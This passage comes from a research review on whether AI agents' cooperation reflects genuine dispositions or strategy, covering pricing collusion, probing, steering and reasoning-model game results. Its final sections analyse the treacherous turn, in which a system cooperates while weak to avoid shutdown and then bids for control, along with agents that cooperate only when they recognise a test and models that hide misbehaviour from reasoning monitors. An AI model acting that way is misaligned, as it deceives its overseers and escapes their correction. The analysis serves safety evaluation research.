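Other pricing studies have reached different conclusions about what keeps prices high. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement-learning agents learned punishments that made deviation unprofitable, but only in some runs. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes Q-learning firms that keep prices high because they never learn the value of undercutting. It also explains the usual distinction between "genuine" collusion, which depends on reward and punishment,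 and "spurious" collusion, in which the algorithms have failed to discover that undercutting would be profitable.

It is less certain how much either kind matters in real markets. The 2025 survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* finds little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

The forced-deviation test must be adapted for language models because their answers can vary even when nothing has changed. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) copies a running market, forces one agent to deviate in one copy, and compares its rival's behaviour across the two. Both copies use the same random seeds, so almost any difference between them comes from the deviation. Earlier work on language models inferred punishment from correlations between one firm's price and its rival's previous price, or from what the agents wrote.

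The method also compares the rival's reaction with that of a seller that does not punish, because a selfish seller has reason to lower its price whenever its rival does. In the market that Calvano and colleagues used, the best price for a single period is about 1.66 if the rival charges 1.93, and about 1.55 if the rival charges 1.66. A seller could therefore cut its price by about 0.11 without punishing its rival.

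High prices can also come from a moral preference. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* includes a pricing game for its fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. The moral version is meant to give some weight to a Kantian concern about what would happen if both agents used the same strategy. In the market described above, two agents that gave this concern the intended weight would charge about 1.71 even in a single period, without any threat of punishment. Customers would still pay more, so an agent's disposition can benefit its partner without benefiting everyone affected.

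### Looking inside the network

Partner tests and forced deviations reveal only what an agent does, but researchers can also check what information its network contains. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018) did this in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* with three agents that earned more reward when each covered a different landmark. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses weighted sums of the activity inside an agent's network, to predict which landmark each of the other agents would eventually cover.

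The probe identified partners' goals correctly 50 to 70 percent of the time from the network's first hidden layer, compared with 33 percent by chance. It was less accurate when given the raw inputs or the second hidden layer. The first layer apparently made information about the goals easier to extract, and some of that information was lost or became less accessible before the network chose an action.

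A probe can also be accurate simply because an agent rarely varies its behavior. Under the standard training method, one agent went to the same landmark in 99 percent of the successful episodes from one run, so a probe could predict its destination almost perfectly by always outputting that landmark. Matiisen and colleagues therefore used their probe on agents trained in a shuffled order, which discouraged each agent from settling into a fixed role.

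The agents trained without shuffling also did poorly with unfamiliar partners. In one run, the researchers paired an agent with two programmed players that always went to fixed landmarks. The group covered all three landmarks in 65 percent of episodes when the landmark left for the agent was its favourite, and in 3 percent when it was its least favourite. Agents trained with shuffling did about equally well with programmed and trained partners.

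Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the agent uses the information it decodes. Suppose a network represents both its partner's past cooperation and the number of rounds left, but cooperates whenever any rounds remain. A probe could decode the partner's past cooperation perfectly, but changing the network's representation of it would never change the agent's choice. The network might have learned that representation for another task, or it might be easy to calculate from the network's inputs.

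To find out whether a feature affects behaviour, researchers have to change it, a technique known as steering. They could record a model's average internal activity with partners who return cooperation, h_R, and with partners who never do, h_N. While the model plays a partner who returns cooperation, they would then add

λ(h_N − h_R)

to its activity, where λ controls the size of the change. If the model stops cooperating, its cooperation probably depends on what kind of partner it represents itself as facing.

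This experiment would need a control that adds random activity of the same size, since a large enough disturbance can disrupt any behaviour. The researchers should also check that the model still understands the payoffs. Continued cooperation would not establish a disposition, because the added activity may have missed the feature that matters.

To test whether a model has a disposition to cooperate, researchers could alter its representation of how much its partner gains. If the partner can't respond, a strategic agent has no use for that information, but an agent that wants to help its partner should give more when it represents the gain as larger. This test is more specific than finding a change that makes the model more cooperative, because such a change might make the model more agreeable in general, or more likely to choose whichever move the prompt calls "cooperate".

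### Valuing reciprocity and using it

If these tests show that an agent cooperates only with partners who cooperate, it may do so because it expects something in return or because it values reciprocity itself. People who value reciprocity help those who have helped them and refuse those who have not. Their behaviour depends on the partner, so it doesn't meet the definition of a general cooperative disposition, but it need not depend on any future return.

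An agent that uses reciprocity responds to what its partner is likely to do next, while one that values reciprocity also responds to what its partner has already done. In most repeated games, the two agents make the same choices because a partner's past behaviour is the best guide to its future behaviour. Researchers can tell them apart by looking at a final decision, when the partner has already acted and can't respond.

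An agent that repays help in a final decision may still only be copying its partner's last move, as Affonso's Claude models may have done. To find out, researchers could sometimes replace the partner's choice with a lottery and tell the agent when they have done so. The table shows what four kinds of agent should do if helping the partner lowers their own payoff.

| What happened before the final decision | Uses reciprocity | Values reciprocity | Copies the last move | Wants to help any partner |
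|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner chose to help | Refuses | Helps | Helps | Helps |
| The partner chose to refuse | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Helps |
| The partner chose to refuse, but the lottery made it help | Refuses | Refuses | Helps | Helps |
| The partner chose to help, but the lottery blocked it | Refuses | Probably helps | Refuses | Helps |

The last two rows are the most informative because the partner's choice and its actual move are opposites. Someone who values reciprocity could reasonably care about outcomes as well as intentions, so the agent might help somewhat less when the lottery blocked its partner. Researchers should therefore compare how often agents help in each row rather than expect perfect agreement with the table.

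Tests should also vary how many points the agent gives up by helping. An agent that values reciprocity may repay a favour when it would lose 1 point and refuse when it would lose 20. That would not make its motive strategic, because people also give up on things they value when they would have to sacrifice a lot for them. If it refuses even when it would lose very little, there is little reason to think it values repaying its partner.

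Agents trained with Advantage Alignment would be useful subjects, but their training rewarded them for returning help in the games they know. A harder test would be to let a partner help the agent in the prisoner's dilemma, then give the agent sole control over some coins in a game with different rules. If the agent shares more with the partner who helped it than with a stranger, and the partner can't affect its later rewards, its reciprocity has carried over to a situation where reciprocating no longer increases the agent's reward.

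## What the results imply for far more capable agents

The value-convergence claim is that an advanced agent that had to cooperate while it developed would come to value cooperation itself, and would keep cooperating after it became too powerful to need partners. Humans are a precedent, since our ancestors depended on one another and many people now help strangers who will never repay them. Brennan and colleagues note that evolutionary theories of preferences allow for this, because selection need not favour preferences that directly maximise an individual's fitness.

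The claim that a long history of profitable cooperation would leave most systems valuing it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, although the two seem to conflict. The thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an extremely capable system could care about nothing except computing more digits of pi. This contradicts the idea that a system would become cooperative just by becoming intelligent enough. But the thesis doesn't address which combinations of intelligence and goals training tends to produce, and experiments on training could provide evidence about that.

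### From a small test to a powerful agent

To apply the existing experiments to a far more capable agent, one has to assume four things:

1. The agent in the experiment learned to cooperate because cooperation paid during its training.
2. It knew during the test that cooperation no longer paid.
3. Whatever kept it cooperating would also be present in a far more capable agent.
4. That motive would still be strong enough when the agent could gain far more by defecting.

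Outsiders can't check how commercial language models learned to cooperate, and the small reinforcement-learning agents whose training they can check have little in common with far more capable agents.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model detected that an incentive was removed. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* compared play with a fixed partner to play with shuffled partners. Shuffling weakens direct reciprocity, and people's cooperation fell from 56.1 to 28.5 percent. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, Gemma's cooperation fell from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi's rose from 28 to 50 percent. Qwen's play could reflect a cooperative disposition or a failure to process the change of partners. Neither a disposition nor a strategy readily explains why Phi cooperated more with shuffled partners.

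More capable models may be better at recognizing that an incentive is gone. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that reasoning models are better at distinguishing social dilemmas that look alike but have different incentives. But a model that can recognize this change can probably also work out that it is in an experiment, and may cooperate for that reason.

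The effect of higher stakes depends on what the agent values. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent that defects on a cooperator gains 2 points and its partner loses 3. If the agent values each of its partner's points as much as w of its own, it cooperates when 3w > 2, or w > 2/3. Multiplying every payoff by a thousand doesn't change its choice, because its partner's loss grows in proportion to its own gain. An agent that instead places a fixed value of 5 points on cooperating would cooperate in the original game, where defecting gains it 2 points, but defect in the larger one, where defecting gains it 2,000. A test at the original payoffs could not distinguish this agent from one with w above 2/3.

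Brennan and colleagues find the same problem with rules of conduct. If an agent uses fixed weights to trade off a task against a rule, a valuable enough task will outweigh the rule, even in situations where people never reward breaking it.

### Reasoning and cooperation that does not pay

There is more evidence on how cooperation changes with capability, because researchers can compare weaker and stronger language models, or the same model with and without extra reasoning. In the evolutionary models described earlier, deliberation made agents less cooperative in one-shot games. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tests whether language models show a similar effect.

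In the first experiment, GPT-4o played a one-round public goods game. Four players each have 100 points and either keep them all or contribute them all. Contributed points are doubled and split equally among the four, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Its contribution rate fell by about 60 percent when it first worked through five or six reasoning steps, and was 33 percent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

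Training can't explain this drop, since the weights were the same throughout. But the extra steps may have given the model a new goal. GPT-4o wrote its own list of steps, and in the example Li and Shirado describe, the last one included ensuring self-interest, which was not part of the prompt's instructions. The experiment therefore can't show whether reasoning revealed a selfish preference or led the model to treat the exercise as one about self-interest.

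Li and Shirado also compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four developers, with 100 trials per game. Each cell shows the result without reasoning, then with it.

| Models compared | Cooperated in prisoner's dilemma | Contributed in public goods game | Share given in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95%, 16% | 96%, 20% | 50%, 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96%, 3% | 100%, 2% | 47%, 30% |
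| DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 3%, 0% | 23%, 0% | 49%, 28% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100%, 96% | 99%, 93% | 41%, 32% |

Reasoning was associated with less cooperation in every comparison, but the size of the difference varied widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still cooperated more than 90 percent of the time in both dilemmas after reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 never cooperated in either, yet it gave away 28 percent of its points in the dictator game. That share is within the range typical of people, so R1 may have been giving the familiar answer to each game instead of calculating its own advantage.

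The prompts also left some of the incentive in place by describing future interaction as uncertain. A selfish model had reason to cooperate if it thought it was likely enough to meet responsive partners again. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, players earn 200 points each if both cooperate and 100 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 300, so the minimum probability is (300 − 200)/(300 − 100), or 0.5. In the public goods game it is one third. The non-reasoning models may have been more generous, or just more inclined to assume that the game would continue.

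*Corrupted by Reasoning* reached a similar conclusion in a game with more ways to make cooperation worthwhile. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model each received 20 tokens and chose between two groups, one of which let its members reward and punish one another. The four non-reasoning models contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview. But o3-mini contributed more as its reasoning effort increased, from 9.3 tokens at the low setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. At the high setting, 66 percent of its contributions were at least 15 tokens and 30 percent were 5 or fewer.

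Each token spent on punishment took three from the player it targeted, so contributing could be the selfish choice. More reasoning may have led o3-mini to contribute more for this reason, in which case the increase is not evidence either way about whether it would cooperate without a reward.

In repeated games, reasoning made little consistent difference to how often models cooperated. Affonso tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with and without reasoning. Claude cooperated 39.8 percent of the time without it and 39.3 percent with it, while Gemini cooperated 28.5 and 26.5 percent of the time. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, cooperated 36.6 percent of the time, compared with 31.0 percent for the closely related DeepSeek-V3. Cooperating often benefits a model in these games, so reasoning about its own advantage need not make it cooperate less.

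Together, the studies suggest that reasoning tends to reduce cooperation when cooperating doesn't clearly benefit the agent, which favours the strategic view. This tendency is far from universal. Most of the newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested already defected in single games without reasoning, although they were prompted to play selfishly.

Li and Shirado also put GPT-4o and o1 in the same groups for ten rounds. In these mixed groups, o1 earned more by free-riding on GPT-4o. But groups of only o1 agents averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of only GPT-4o agents. If users choose whichever agent earns the most within its group, they will select free-riders, even though everyone ends up worse off. An agent developed under that kind of selection would not have had to cooperate, so the value-convergence claim wouldn't apply to it.

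### Help that costs nothing

A model that refuses to sacrifice its own points might still help when it loses nothing by helping. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, tested this possibility with groups of ten copies of the same model. Each agent had tasks that required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. Sending a piece carried no penalty, and the sender kept its own copy. The prompt told every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue.

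Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange at a time to find out why groups did badly. With automatic requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to share. With automatic sharing, they only had to ask for information and submit finished tasks. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the number completed by a simple program that always asked, shared and submitted.

| Model | Ordinary play | Automatic requests | Automatic sharing |
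|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |

Both o3 models and GPT-5-mini did well when they had no control over sharing, but badly when they could choose whether to share. In ordinary play, o3 completed far fewer tasks than the weaker o3-mini, but the two were almost equal when requests were automatic. Their overall results therefore don't show that the more capable model was less willing to share.

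Across the study's eight models, the correlation between general capability and ordinary performance was only 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data can't rule out a strong relationship in either direction.

Yadav and colleagues attribute the low scores under automatic requests to deliberate withholding. This explanation is more convincing for o3 than for o3-mini. About 39 percent of o3's private reasoning passages mentioned withholding information or using it as leverage, while none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's or Claude Sonnet 4's did. A bonus for each piece shared, worth a tenth of a task, almost tripled o3's output. But o3-mini answered 95 percent of requests in ordinary play, so the large number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed it.

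Refusing to help when the helper would lose nothing is stronger evidence against a cooperative disposition than refusing to make a sacrifice. The help these agents gave is only weak evidence for such a disposition, because they lost nothing by giving it and were following instructions. Brennan and colleagues mention an August 2026 investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which found OpenAI agents helping others without any benefit to themselves. That finding is inconclusive because it does not show how the agents acquired the behaviour.

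### Opposite trends between developers

Affonso's data show different cooperation trends across successive models from different developers, which suggests that greater capability does not steadily increase or reduce cooperation. The models in each row of the table played under the same experimental design, and the figures cover all ten cooperation games.

| Model line | Cooperation in successive versions |
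|---|---|
| OpenAI, Mini models | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% |
| OpenAI, larger models | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.0 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 28.5%, Gemini 3 56.8% |
| Google, Pro models | Gemini 3 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 35.7% |
| Anthropic, Sonnet models | Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9% |
| Anthropic, Opus models | Opus 4.5 70.4%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

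Affonso emphasises that OpenAI's cooperation collapsed while Google's rose, but the collapse occurred only in OpenAI's small models. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated about twice as often as GPT-5.3. Google's Pro models also moved in the opposite direction from its Flash models. Affonso suggests that larger models can better represent the cooperative norms in their pretraining text, while later training changes how much those norms affect behaviour. This explanation fits the data but can't be tested with them, because outsiders don't know how the developers changed their training.

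The increase in cooperation among Google's models also came mainly in rounds when cooperating could benefit them because their partners could still respond. Gemini 2.0 Flash cooperated in 1 percent of last rounds, and Gemini 3 Pro, which cooperated much more overall, did so in none. The overall rates alone don't show this pattern. Anthropic's newest models are the main counterexample because they do cooperate in last rounds, although they could be reciprocating without considering that the game is about to end.

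Developers have released more capable models since Affonso's study. Cooperation changed so much between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 that neither the rising nor the falling trends are a good basis for predicting how the newer models behave.

### Cooperation under weakness

Even a stable trend might break once an agent became powerful enough to ignore its partners. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called one version of this a treacherous turn. A system whose goals conflict with its developers' goals cooperates while it is weak, because they could otherwise shut it down or retrain it, and stops once it is strong enough to get its way. Carl Shulman argued in 2010 that cooperation by a weak system is poor evidence of how a strong one will act.

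Suppose that the agent values continued cooperation at C, a successful bid for control at W and a failed one at L. If the bid would succeed with probability p, a purely strategic agent cooperates as long as

C ≥ pW + (1 − p)L.

If C is 10, W is 100 and L is 0, the agent cooperates until its chance of success passes 10 percent. Tests run when that chance is 1 percent will show steady cooperation, just as they would for an agent that values its partners. In SovSim, some kings similarly held back until the last month, although they had full power from the start.

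One reply is that training may fix an agent's dispositions before the agent is able to fake them. An agent that can't yet plan a long deception can't cooperate as part of one. If early training gives it some concern for its partners, and it later learns to plan, it will plan with that concern among its goals. It would then have a reason to preserve that concern, just as an agent with hostile goals would have a reason to hide them. Those who expect deception also have to explain why training would produce a hidden goal and a plan to conceal it when a direct tendency to cooperate would earn the same reward.

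The sceptic can answer that training doesn't have to produce a plan at first. An agent may begin with a simple habit of pursuing reward and learn only later that cooperation is a means to it. This agent would earn the same reward during training as one that cares about its partners, so the reward wouldn't favour concern for others. Training against visible defection could even make matters worse. Brennan and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers penalised models for misbehaviour that appeared in their written reasoning. Under strong enough pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping it.

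The disagreement is partly about timing. The hopeful reply holds only if cooperative values form before the agent understands when cooperation benefits it, and then survive the rest of its training. Piche and colleagues found that selfish training wore away language models' initial cooperation, while the small networks that Brennan and colleagues trained kept a learned rule if they continued to replay their earlier experience. Early dispositions can therefore last under some conditions, but researchers have not yet tracked whether one survives as an agent becomes able to overpower its partners.

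### The asymmetry of evidence

Defection is more informative in these tests than continued cooperation. If agents automatically came to value whatever cooperation they had learned, they would all keep cooperating when they knew it no longer benefited them, so an agent that understands the change and defects is a counterexample. Whatever taught Gemini 3 Pro to cooperate in earlier rounds evidently didn't make it value cooperation enough to continue in the last one. This doesn't refute the weaker claims that some kinds of training often produce cooperative values, or that longer training in more varied situations would.

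Continued cooperation can't establish that an agent values it if the agent understands the test. Suppose that a researcher initially thinks an agent is equally likely to value cooperation or to be purely strategic. An agent that values cooperation always cooperates in the test, while a strategic agent does so only if it recognises the test, which happens with probability q. After seeing the agent cooperate, the researcher should believe that it values cooperation with probability

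1/(1 + q).

That is 91 percent if q is 0.1, but only 53 percent if q is 0.9. The same result becomes less informative as agents get better at recognising tests.

More tests help only if a strategic agent sometimes fails to recognise them. Suppose it has a 90 percent chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, and cooperates only when it does. It would then pass 20 tests in a row about 12 percent of the time, so a perfect record would raise a researcher's confidence that the agent's cooperation is genuine from 50 to 89 percent. But similar tests contain similar clues, and an agent that recognises one will probably recognise most of the others. Twenty games with the same kind of prompt may therefore provide little more evidence than one. Researchers would probably learn more by examining what drives the agent's choices internally, or by recording how its cooperation developed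 before it could recognise tests.
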